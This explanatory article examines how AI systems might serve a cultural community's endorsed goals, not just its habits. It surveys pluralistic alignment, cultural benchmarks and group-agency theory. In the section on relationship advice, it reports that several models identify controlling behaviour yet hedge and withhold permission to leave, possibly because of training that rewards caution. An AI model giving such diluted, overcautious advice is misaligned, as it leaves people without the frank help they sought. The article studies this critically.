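# AI systems that serve the aims of a particular cultural community

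## What would it mean for an AI system to serve a community's goals?

Most people who use a chatbot use one that a large company built for everyone. The company usually trains it on mostly English text and decides which answers count as helpful, polite or safe. Some researchers and communities instead want AI systems that follow one community's values and work towards its aims. A community here is a group whose members share an identity, practices or institutions, such as a tribe, a congregation, a language group or an online forum. Its culture is the values, norms and practices that its members share, pass on and change over time.

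*Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson, 2022) does not aim for a perfect "culturally competent" AI, arguing that people constantly transmit and transform their culture and that no technology can easily fix it in one form. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, follows the critic Raymond Williams in recognizing that social and economic groups within a nation also have their own cultures, and warns against reducing any of them to a stereotype.

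"Culturally attuned" is one of the more common terms researchers use for AI that fits a culture. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), a preprint from a University of Washington team, argued that a universal moral code for AI is difficult or even impossible to construct, so an AI's values should be attuned to the culture around it. The journal version, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), is milder and calls a universal code "challenging". The team wanted a machine that picks up a culture by observation, as a child does. *Towards a Multidisciplinary Vision for Culturally Inclusive Generative AI* (Biega, Born and colleagues, 2025) also speaks of designing "a culturally-attuned generative AI". It is the organisers' report on a January 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, attended by 28 computer scientists, social scientists, humanities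 scholars and people from the creative industries. The participants spent much of their time on which parts of a culture anyone should encode at all, who should govern that decision, and whether local communities could train their own models without spending too much money or losing too much quality.

### Knowing a culture, respecting it, and working for it

An AI system can know a community's culture and respect its norms without pursuing an aim that the community has set. For example, pregnant women in a rural district might consult an AI health adviser by phone. The adviser would show knowledge of the culture by speaking the local dialect and using the right names for local foods and illnesses. It would respect the district's modesty norms by asking whether the woman is alone before raising anything intimate, and by using the indirect expressions that a midwife there would use. It would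 serve the community's goals if it also worked to get more women to come for a first check-up within the first three months of pregnancy, because the village clinic committee chose that target.

An AI system can know about a community without respecting its values. In The Jakarta Post's *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias* (2026), a researcher who has studied Indonesia for more than thirty years describes a friend who asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, about a family dispute. In flawless Indonesian, it advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries. This advice fits poorly with the weight that Indonesian families tend to give to consensus and harmony. One anecdote proves little, but *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a meal plan recommends ingredients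 that the user's culture forbids, and attributes it to the system treating culture as irrelevant to the request. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson likewise distinguish two harms: a virtual assistant that performs poorly in a dialect creates a barrier, while a text generator that mixes sacred words with profane ones violates a value.

*Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a model's awareness (whether it has the cultural facts), sensitivity (how it frames them) and competence (whether it can adapt as the conversation goes on). In the paper's example, a user from Japan wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. An aware system mentions that Japanese workplaces value formality. A sensitive system avoids presenting this as a universal rule, since regions, generations and firms differ. A competent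 system adjusts its help to what the user goes on to say about the colleague. The paper finds that most existing tests measure only knowledge.

All three levels concern how a system talks with a user. An AI health adviser could score perfectly on each and still work towards a target set by an insurer or a ministry, because cultural knowledge doesn't determine whose purpose a system serves. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Means Breaking the Western Monopoly on AI Meaning*, complain that current AI's "governing purpose was never defined by, or for, the communities" it is now claimed to serve. They write as advocates, but the point holds whatever one thinks of the companies involved.

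In practice, the third ability depends on the other two, because an adviser that uses the wrong dialect or asks indelicate questions will not reach its target. The abilities can also conflict. Suppose women in the village do not speak of a pregnancy until it shows, but the committee wants early visits. The adviser has to encourage those visits without making anyone announce a pregnancy, perhaps by offering an appointment that looks like any other.

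### What people do and what they have decided

Suppose further that most women in the village first go to the clinic in the fifth month. This is a descriptive norm, meaning what members of a community in fact do or accept. The committee's target is an endorsed goal, an aim that a community has adopted through a process its members accept. (Whether a group can have goals at all, beyond those of its members, is a philosophical dispute of its own.)

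If developers build the adviser from clinic records and recordings of village conversation, it will present the fifth month as the normal time to visit. When a woman who is eight weeks pregnant asks when she should go, the answer that best fits the data is to wait three months. That answer matches the village's behaviour but works against its goal. Communities often adopt a goal because they are unhappy with what they do now, and in those cases a system that faithfully imitates their current behaviour will miss the goal by about as much as they do.

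Much of the research on cultural AI aims for systems that reflect a community as it is, sometimes without saying so. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) quotes, in order to criticise the field's habits, a definition of cultural alignment in which AI systems "mirror the collective beliefs, values, and norms" of a group. The University of Washington agents learned from how people played a cooking game, and acquired traits that reflect what Oliveira and colleagues call the "group's average behavior".

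Social psychologists have a category between the two, the injunctive norm, which is what people approve of as opposed to what they do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) distinguishes approval from behaviour with two questions about someone who witnesses wrongdoing: "Is it right to report?" and "Do people report?" The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains the difference through expectations. As *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) summarises her account, people follow a descriptive norm because they expect others to do the same, and a social norm because they also believe that others think they ought to.

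Current language models seem to be worse at predicting what a community thinks people should do than what people actually do. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) tested models on predictions of social reactions and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. When the people involved had close ties, the average was 0.69 for what people do and 0.62 for what a community thinks they should do. For weaker ties, the averages were 0.56 and 0.46. The gap is modest, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn a community's values by asking a model.

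An AI system could understand a community's injunctive norms perfectly and still not know which goals it has endorsed, because an injunctive norm can exist without anyone deciding on it. The villagers may all feel that a decent woman keeps an early pregnancy quiet, though no meeting ever resolved it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) distinguishes implicit norms, such as how far apart people stand to talk, for which no community has a standard wording, from explicit norms, such as laws, which members can state in shared language. A goal that a committee has adopted is explicit, since the members had to put it into words before they could agree to it, and this makes it easier to give to a machine than most of the culture around it.

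It is hard to tell from an AI system's outputs whether it is pursuing a community's goal. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models with the way particular organisations make decisions and found that, in one domain, models with about equally accurate outputs differed greatly in how closely they followed an organisation's decision process. For example, two AI health advisers might both recommend an early visit, one because its builders gave it a community health committee's target and the other because its builders designed it to raise the clinic's income. Their advice would differ only when an early visit stopped being profitable.

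### Where a goal can enter a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers use an enormous body of writing to adjust the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. If writers in the training text answer a question one way far more often than another, the model will give those answers in roughly the same proportions. According to the Jakarta Post article, about 89.7 percent of the training text for Llama 2, an older model from Meta, was in English.

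Fine-tuning changes how an existing model behaves by training it further on a smaller set of examples. These can be answers for the model to imitate, or preference pairs, in which a person has marked one of two answers to the same prompt as better. To the prompt "I am eight weeks pregnant, do I need the clinic yet?", one answer might say that most women here go in the fifth month, and another that the clinic sees women privately from now on. Committee members mark the second as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use thousands of such choices to train a separate reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs directly.

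Preference pairs are informative only to the extent that the people who mark them agree. *LIVS* (2025) describes a project that used community members' comparisons to fine-tune an image generator for designing public spaces. About half of the comparisons were neutral, which the paper presents as a sign of tensions that no single setting of the model could resolve.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the user's words. Unlike fine-tuning, it doesn't change the model's parameters. *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty* (2025) used both methods, instructing a model to act as a Russian war blogger in one condition and fine-tuning it on the community's own writing in another. A committee can read a system prompt and change it in an afternoon, whereas nobody can read a goal off a model's parameters. However, although one sentence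 of a prompt can state the committee's target, it can't capture a dialect.

### Between everyone and each person

In AI research, alignment means fitting a system's behaviour to human intentions and values, but this definition doesn't specify how many people's. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) describe two usual approaches and propose a third. Most deployed systems follow one standard for all users, which they argue marginalises minorities' norms. Fitting a model to each individual avoids this, but it is expensive and there is little data on any one person. They propose community-level alignment as a "middle ground", which pools the noisy signals of people who share an identity and norms and fits the model to the group.

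The argument depends on members of a community agreeing with one another more than with outsiders. Lin and Wei assume high agreement within groups, but they allow for exceptions, since one task in their benchmark is to predict how opinion divides inside a community. To identify a community's values, they have a language model summarise the fifty most upvoted posts in a Reddit discussion group into a statement of the group's shared values, which the group does not vote on. Choosing whether to align a system to everyone, a community or one person is therefore separate from checking whether those people endorse the values attributed to them. A system can be aligned to the right community and still reflect only its members' habits, rather than values they endorse.

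Researchers also often identify communities by language. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, counts 25 papers that treat alignment as fit to particular users and 21 that study it across languages, often using language as a proxy for community. Language may be an adequate proxy for norms of politeness, but it is a poor guide to goals, because two neighbouring villages can share a dialect and have clinic committees with different targets.

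### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard vocabulary for AI that serves people with differing values. It defines three ways a model can be pluralistic, and the health adviser would behave quite differently under each.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, where an ordinary model picks one. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or if a significant part of the population would accept it. The adviser would set out the case for an early visit and the reasons why some families prefer to wait. Someone has to decide which answers to include, though, and if they choose badly the result is false balance,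 which is a danger in medicine.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70 percent of the population would answer *y*, the model answers *y* 70 percent of the time. This suits simulated surveys, and Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for such uses. It would be an absurd rule for the adviser, which would tell seven women in ten to wait if seven in ten villagers thought waiting was best. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises two further objections. First, it is unclear which population should count. Second, the spread of opinion in any population is partly a product of its inequalities, and a model that copied the opinions faithfully would reproduce those inequalities.

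Ordinary fine-tuning also seems to make this kind of match worse. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training. They measured the distance between each model's spread of answers and that of real survey respondents, where 0 means identical. For Google's Gemma 7B and respondents in Japan, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and it also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. These models were small by present standards, and the result may not hold for current ones.

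A steerable model gives answers that faithfully reflect a specified attribute, which may be a value, a school of thought or "groups of people from a shared culture". Most work on cultural alignment concerns steerable models, and a system that serves a community's goals is also one. Its answers depend heavily on how the attribute is specified. If the adviser's builders enter a label, such as "women of this district", the model has to infer what those women think. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes invite stereotypes, and that a population, unlike a definite ethical framework, may have no single faithful answer because its members disagree. The model has much less to infer if the builders enter the committee's written target, and the committee can then check the answers against its own text.

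## How well do general-purpose models serve particular communities now?

Researchers have tested general-purpose models (AI models built to serve many users and tasks) against national surveys, Reddit votes and questions written by speakers of one language. Most scores are low, but some of the tests have flaws that make a low score hard to interpret. None of the tests measures whether a model works towards a goal that a community has endorsed.

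### Countries as communities

An influential early test treated each country as one culture. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys to five OpenAI models. They later extended the work to GPT-4o, released in May 2024. In the surveys, representative samples of people in more than a hundred countries answer questions on topics such as the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion and whether greater respect for authority would be good. A method by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel turns the ten answers into a point on a map. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular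 values. Tao and colleagues could then measure how far each model lay from each of 107 countries and territories.

When told to answer as "an average human being", all five models gave answers closest to those from English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 4.10 from Jordan's.

They then tried "cultural prompting", telling the model that it is an average person born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the country it was imitating fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and it moved closer to the survey answers for 71 percent of countries. For Jordan the distance shrank from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it grew from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Naming the country made the model answer according to how it represents that country, and for more than a quarter of countries those answers were no closer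 to the survey than its default answers.

These models are now old, and Tao and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English. They warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations. A national average is also a poor guide to one village or congregation.

### Predicting a forum's preferences

CommunityBench, which Lin and Wei built to accompany their proposal for community-level alignment, tests models on communities much smaller than nations. It contains 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities, covering December 2020 to September 2025. Each item includes a post and an average of four of its comments. Lin and Wei chose comments that differed in popularity and emotional tone, and dropped any that were too similar. The model also receives a profile of the community written by GPT-4o.

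They gave 17 models four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Pick the comment the community preferred | 40.3% correct (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Preference distribution prediction | Estimate how support divided among the comments | 34.5% correct on the most popular comment (Grok-4) |
| Community identification | Work out which community produced a given pattern of support | 84.3% correct (GPT-4o) |
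| Community-consistent generation | Write a reply that fits the community's values and style | Highest rating in paired comparisons (DeepSeek-R1) |

Guessing among the four options would give a score of about 25 percent on the first task. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 29.6 percent, so the models ranged from slightly to moderately better than chance. Lin and Wei give no score for members of the communities, so it is hard to judge how bad 40 percent is. Regular users of a forum might also struggle to guess which of four quite different comments won.

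Models did even worse at estimating how opinion divides. Lin and Wei compared each model's ranking of the comments with the actual ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The best score was 0.17. A model that can't rank the opinions can't tell a sizeable minority from a few individuals, which matters if it is meant to recognise dissent within a community.

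The much higher score for community identification, 84 percent, seems to come mostly from recognising topics. Lin and Wei repeated the task without showing the models how support had divided, and GPT-4o kept 92 percent of its accuracy. A model can match a thread about sourdough to a bakers' forum without any information about what bakers value.

Three models judged the writing task by majority vote. Their verdicts closely matched those of human annotators, although one judge, GPT-4o, was also a contestant and had written the profiles. DeepSeek-R1 won easily, despite doing badly on the other tasks, where it had to choose an option. In the distribution task, it named the most popular comment only 9.6 percent of the time, far below chance, which suggests a technical failure rather than ignorance of what communities prefer. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers,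 and Lin and Wei capped every response at 1,024 tokens (roughly, word fragments), so it may often have reached the limit before giving an answer.

Accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers, as expected, since large forums leave more text online for models to learn from. This is a problem for the groups most likely to want a system of their own. Most villages, for example, have written far less online than a forum with a few thousand subscribers.

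The strongest models tested in CommunityBench, such as GPT-4o and Grok-4, are well behind those available in late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Size alone didn't help much. Lin and Wei report that accuracy on the first task rises steadily with size, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 improved only from 35.3 to 36.8 percent between its 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 32-billion one. More context about the community did help. Models performed better with a summary than with only the forum's basic description, and better still with raw conversations.

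### What an upvote shows

CommunityBench's "correct" answers depend on votes, but Reddit publishes only upvotes minus downvotes for each comment. A score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes. For the original post, Reddit also publishes the percentage of votes that were upvotes, and Lin and Wei use that percentage to estimate the hidden votes on the comments.

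Suppose 90 percent of the votes on a post were upvotes. On the simplest reading of the method, a comment with a net score of 80 then has about 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes, and one with a net score of 16 has about 18 and 2. Lin and Wei add imaginary votes to each comment, in the same 90-to-10 proportion, so that a few real votes can't produce an extreme estimate. They then divide each comment's upvotes by the total upvotes for all the options. Without the imaginary votes, the first comment would get 83 percent of the community's preference and the second 17 percent.

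This assumes that voters were as divided over every comment as they were over the post. A comment that split the forum in half and one that a few people mildly liked can end up with the same estimated support if their net scores match. The estimates of how divided voters were are therefore the least trustworthy part of the data, and errors in the benchmark may explain some of the models' poor performance at predicting that division.

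Even perfect vote counts would be weak evidence of a community's values. People upvote comments that are funny, or that appeared early so more people saw them, and outsiders can vote too. Lin and Wei describe votes as a scalable proxy for collective preference and suggest adding moderation records and evidence of whether people follow a forum's rules. These would help because a rule that moderators enforce is closer to an endorsed goal than an upvote count is.

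### Advice that stops short of "leave"

Reddit's r/relationship_advice forum has unusually clear norms. Its members are blunt and often tell people to end the relationship. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared their advice with that of four AI models on 11,565 posts from October 2025 to January 2026, using the highest-voted comment of at least 200 characters on each post. The models received only the text of the post, so their replies show what they do by default.

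In one post, a woman says her husband monitors her phone, criticises her friendships and times her trips to the grocery store. The top comment calls this controlling behaviour, tells her she doesn't need his permission to live her life, and advises her to start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, calls the situation "a really challenging dynamic" and suggests an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

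Van Nuenen measured the difference across thousands of posts by counting words such as "divorce" and "break up", and words such as "stay", "communicate" and "forgive". His "leave ratio" is the first group's share of the total. The forum's top comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. He also compared phrases that give permission to act ("you can leave") with phrases that only affirm or sympathise ("you deserve better"). Permission phrases outnumbered the others five to one in the comments but were outnumbered about four to one in the models' replies.

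The models used terms such as "gaslighting" and "red flags" about as often as the forum did, so they seem to have recognised the same problems. In a separate exercise, four models categorised the posts, and all four chose a category involving harm for 891 of them. Even on those posts, the models' leave ratio was 0.39, against 0.64 for the forum. The paper's title calls this recognition without authorization, meaning that the models identify the harm but don't tell the person that she may act on it.

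The paper emphasizes 153 posts where at least 70 percent of the qualifying comments used the language of leaving. On these posts, the ratio was 0.87 for the top comments and between 0.34 and 0.57 for the models. Van Nuenen observes that the gap is widest where the forum is most certain, and argues that this points to a fixed ceiling on how directive the models will be. However, choosing posts for their high share of leave language guarantees a high ratio for the forum. The models' average ratio also rose, from about 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on these, and was roughly half the forum's in both cases. The four models seem to follow the forum's judgement, but much more weakly.

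Word counts are also a crude measure. "Separate" is on the list of leave words, so advice to keep separate bank accounts would count as advice to leave. But the broad contrast is probably real. Two people independently compared 50 pairs of replies, and they agreed on which reply was more inclined towards leaving in all 20 cases where both saw a clear difference.

All four models were low-cost, and stronger models may give different advice. But inability can't fully explain the results, because the models closed 38 percent of the gap on leaving and 48 percent of the gap on hedging when told to reply as a commenter on the forum would. However, they became even more likely to sympathise instead of giving permission. Under this instruction, DeepSeek's model wrote "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. Training that rewards caution is a plausible cause, but the study can't separate its effects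 from those of the training text.

The forum's score is not a reliable guide to the right answer. As van Nuenen points out, commenters hear one side of a story, can't check whether the person has money or anywhere to go, and never find out what happened. Voting on the forum rewards certainty and hides ambivalence. Many of the posts with high agreement also fit familiar patterns such as infidelity, so the agreement may reflect habit as much as insight. Still, the comparison shows that general-purpose assistants have their own style of advice, which amounts to a position on how people should handle their relationships. By default, they will not give the advice a community wants its members to hear, whether that is "you are allowed to go" or "go and speak to your elders first".

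### Suggestions that change how people write

Models can also affect a culture by changing what its members produce. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 118 people from India and the United States wrote about cultural subjects with and without an AI model's suggestions. The suggestions increased the Americans' writing efficiency more than the Indians'. They also moved the Indian participants towards Western styles, changing both what they wrote about and how they wrote. In the paper's illustration, a sentence beginning "My favorite celebrity is" ends with Sylvester Stallone.

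The participants were free to reject every suggestion, and the experiment concerned particular writing tasks, so it can't show whether people go on writing this way once the suggestions stop. Still, it shows a harm that a questionnaire given to a model would miss, because a model could answer every survey question about India correctly and still lead an Indian writer towards an American way of describing a festival. The effect could also reach a community's stated goals. If a village clinic committee uses a writing assistant to draft its targets, the document may pick up some of the assistant's tendencies that it is supposed to correct.

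### How much of a score comes from the test

Surveys like the one Tao and colleagues used are the cheapest way to test a model's cultural values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind such tests. The first is stability, meaning that the score reflects the model and would hold if the tester asked the questions differently. The second is extrapolability, meaning that a model matching a culture on a few issues will also match it on others. The third is that prompts can reliably steer a model towards a particular culture. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), Khan and colleagues tested five leading models and found failures on all three assumptions.

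The results for Finland and Taiwan already cast doubt on steerability. On stability, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, asked GPT-4o to answer 72 two-option questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. They used three formats: picking an option outright, reasoning before picking, and writing something longer, such as an editorial or a social media post. A higher score meant that the model's spread of answers more closely matched that of real respondents. For China, the score was 0.60 when the model picked outright and 0.68 when it reasoned first. The other countries showed smaller differences in the same direction, and the margins of error overlap, so this is suggestive at best.

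The longer pieces of writing pose a bigger problem for survey-based tests. The researchers found no position they could classify in 29 to 40 percent of these pieces, compared with under 2 percent of responses when the model had to pick an option. People mostly use chatbots for open-ended requests, so forcing a choice may produce an opinion that the model would rarely express in ordinary use.

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the earlier mapping exercise with twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and measured how far the answers moved for reasons that have nothing to do with culture. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

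NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of spread. σ_seed is the spread in a model's answers when it receives the same prompt ten times with different random settings. σ_prompt is the spread across 30 wordings of the instructions, and σ_culture is the spread between the average answers of different models. When the ratio exceeds 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, so a single run of the test can't reliably distinguish that model from the rest.

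The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs, or 42 percent. GPT-4o failed on six of its ten questions. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the original study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. Two of the twelve models had no position on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions.

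The ratio's denominator, σ_culture, is the difference between models. If all models gave much the same answers, σ_culture would be tiny and every ratio would be very high, even if each model answered consistently. A high ratio therefore undermines claims that one model is more Western than another, but not the claim that they all lean the same way. All ten models that could be placed on the map fell in the self-expression half under neutral instructions, including those from Chinese developers, though Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest, was closer to the middle than GPT-4o. This evidence supports the general lean fairly well, but not a statement such as "this model is closest to Finland".

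### Checklists and stereotypes

Better statistics would not satisfy critics who think these tests are based on the wrong idea of culture. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* describes a common procedure. Developers compile a list of statements, such as "Singaporeans value being on time", or questions, such as where in Singapore to find the Merlion, a well-known statue. They train or test a model on the list and call the model aligned if its answers resemble it. The paper objects that this "simplifies culture into static stereotypes", because people's practices depend on the situation and keep changing while the list stays the same. Developers can follow this procedure without explaining what a culturally good answer would be, or why an answer that resembles the list would be one.

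The alternative it proposes comes from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid but only the wink communicates something. A "thick" description records that difference, and the paper recommends that models produce "thick outputs" that respond to it. A checklist could test whether the rural health adviser knows the local word for pregnancy. The adviser would produce a thick output if it noticed that a woman who says she has been tired lately, while her mother-in-law is in the room, may be telling it that she is pregnant.

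On this view, alignment is a property of particular conversations, and no single score can describe a model. The paper recommends feedback from varied groups of users and ethnographic study, in which researchers observe people using the system in their own surroundings. These methods would catch failures that a quiz misses, but they are slow, and the paper reports no trial of them. A clinic committee choosing between two models next month needs a way to compare them beforehand. A flawed test may be better than none, as long as nobody mistakes it for a measure of the whole culture.

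Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, criticizes the definitions of culture behind the tests. Softmax is the function that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities, boosting likely words at the expense of unlikely ones. He uses it as a metaphor for the way models replace distinctive expressions with the most common ones, so that what is statistically probable passes for what is culturally appropriate. Many evaluations rely on the work of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who rated countries on dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Mwesigwa thinks testers should not begin with any fixed definition, and should ask "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?" For the health adviser, this would mean finding out when the district's modesty norms apply, since they matter a great deal when a woman describes a symptom but hardly at all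 when she asks what time the clinic opens.

His position is less sceptical than it may sound. He follows the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu in holding that some features of thought and concern for others are universal, since otherwise people from different cultures could not communicate. He does not say how to turn the question "when is culture?" into an evaluation. People who live by the relevant norms are probably best placed to do that.

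### Tests that communities write

If outsiders' checklists produce stereotypes, communities could write their own tests. ChatBlackGPT is an AI assistant that, according to *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants* (2025), Black people designed and developed for Black users. It launched in June 2024 and pays explicit attention to topics concerning the Black community and the African diaspora. To check whether it serves Black Americans better than ChatGPT does, Johnson, Reddick and Smith (2025) propose a benchmark called CIVIQ in *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark for Community Values*. Erin Reddick is affiliated with ChatBlackGPT. The paper is a research plan with no results.

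The plan adapts KorNAT, a benchmark of South Korean values and common knowledge. The team would collect about 1,500 topics, some from the past year's coverage in Black media outlets such as The Root and Blavity, and some from long-running conflicts over issues such as reparations and school funding. A language model would draft survey questions from articles on these topics, and trained Black editors would revise them twice. Black historians and educators would supply material for a separate set of knowledge questions. The survey would have 4,000 questions about values and 6,000 about knowledge, and the team hopes for more than 6,000 respondents. It would recruit them mainly at local events and deliberately include groups that surveys often miss, such as African immigrants and people who have been in prison.

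This answers part of the objection about stereotypes, because the topics would come from current arguments among Black Americans and the sample would include people who disagree. But the scoring discourages models from reflecting that disagreement. On each values question, a model's score is the share of respondents who chose the same option. If 45 percent strongly agree with a statement, a model that strongly agrees scores 0.45. A model therefore gets the highest possible total by giving the most popular answer every time. A model that explained how opinion divides, or gave the view of a minority of Black Americans on some question, would lose points.

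The maximum possible score is also low wherever people disagree. Johnson and colleagues say that an average above 0.5 would indicate alignment with the majority, but the best score any model could achieve on KorNAT's five-point questions was 0.450. The Korean team merged the options into agree, neutral and disagree, which raised the maximum to 0.626, and CIVIQ may do the same.

Using general-purpose language models to write the questions may introduce the slant that the benchmark is supposed to detect. The team also plans to use ChatBlackGPT to help write knowledge questions, and to test both general-purpose and culturally informed models on the benchmark. A model has an advantage on questions it helped write, so human revision of those questions will matter a lot.

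*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAB-Igbo, a benchmark of 296 questions built from Igbo community sources, on subjects including kinship, burial, food and proverbs. Igbo is a language of southern Nigeria with about 30 million speakers, and native speakers checked every question. The team had reason to distrust question templates from elsewhere, since an earlier benchmark meant to reflect local life asked for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving.

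Each question comes in English and Igbo, and in two formats. The model either chooses from four answers or, without any options, explains the answer in two to four sentences. The wrong options represent particular kinds of misunderstanding. For instance, one proverb teaches that people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. One wrong option is that everyone must receive an equal individual portion, which replaces the Igbo rule with Western individualism.

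Uzor and colleagues tested eight models and compared the formats on 59 of the questions. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 percent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2 and 26.0 percent. None of the others exceeded 4.5 percent on explanations, including AfriqueQwen, which had Africa-specific training. For most of the models, the explanations were about as inaccurate in English as in Igbo, so the main problem was a lack of knowledge rather than translation.

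The test's design probably explains part of the gap. Some of the wrong options may be too easy to spot. For example, the one about equal portions says that they must be "strictly divided" to promote "absolute egalitarianism", and a model could rule it out by its tone. A single Igbo linguist marked all the explanations, so nobody knows whether a second would have been as strict. The models are also old by October 2026 standards. Even so, the best model's gap of more than 70 points is hard to attribute to strict marking alone, and it suggests that high scores on multiple-choice tests of culture deserve little trust.

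Automated marking doesn't solve the shortage of expert markers. When Uzor and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other models' explanations, its marks agreed closely with the linguist's on language quality but hardly at all on cultural accuracy, where they were much too high. A community that writes its own test therefore also needs members with the time and knowledge to mark the answers each time it considers a new model.

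Having community members write a test also doesn't settle whose version of the culture it contains. Uzor and colleagues included two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi, to see whether models could distinguish them. When they told a model to answer as someone from one state or the other, its accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points. This can't show whether the models could distinguish the states, because the correct option was the same for both. The team also changed or removed any question on which its native speakers could not agree. That is sensible for a test of facts, but it leaves out the customs that Igbo people disagree about, where it matters most whose answer a model gives.

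## Can a community have goals, and who can speak for it?

People who build an AI system for a community can't drop the questions its members disagree on, as the Igbo benchmark could when its native speakers disagreed, because those are often the decisions the system has to carry out. Suppose a village owns recordings of its oldest speakers and could use them to build a voice model, a program that speaks the village's language in voices like theirs. Some villagers want to release the model to the public and others don't. Telling an AI system to "do what the village wants" only helps if the village itself, and not just some of its members, wants something.

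### A summary of members' aims, or an aim of the group's own

On one view, a community's goals are only a summary of its members' goals. "The village wants earlier check-ups" then means that most villagers want them, and a good enough poll would reveal everything about the village's goals.

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue instead that some groups are genuine agents over and above their members. They consider whether companies, churches and states are such agents or only collections of individuals that misleadingly appear unified. An agent, in their sense, is anything that forms a picture of its situation, has aims, and acts on those aims in light of that picture. A group can do this if its members have a reliable way of settling what the group believes and wants.

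A community doesn't need a group mind to have goals. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic", which means that a council's aims depend on what its members think and do. Leo Townsend, who is sceptical of the theory, reports that Pettit finds an older view intolerably mysterious. On that view, which Pettit traces to Hegel, a transcendent force animates a collection of people and turns them into a single agent.

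According to *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023), a group agent must be able to act flexibly as its goals require. Its members must follow a voice that speaks for the group, which can be an authorised spokesperson or a voice they construct, for example by voting under agreed rules. The group can then make commitments and honour them.

A tribal council may well meet these conditions. It has a known membership, it votes, its chair can sign an agreement with an AI developer, and next year's council will regard itself as bound by that agreement. A diaspora may not meet them, because nobody can commit all its members to a goal, even if they share a language, a cuisine and a history and most of them want the same thing. So a diaspora can have descriptive norms without being able to adopt an endorsed goal. An association within the diaspora may qualify, though its goals are then the association's.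 An online forum is an intermediate case, since moderators can adopt rules that users go along with, but upvotes don't commit users to anything.

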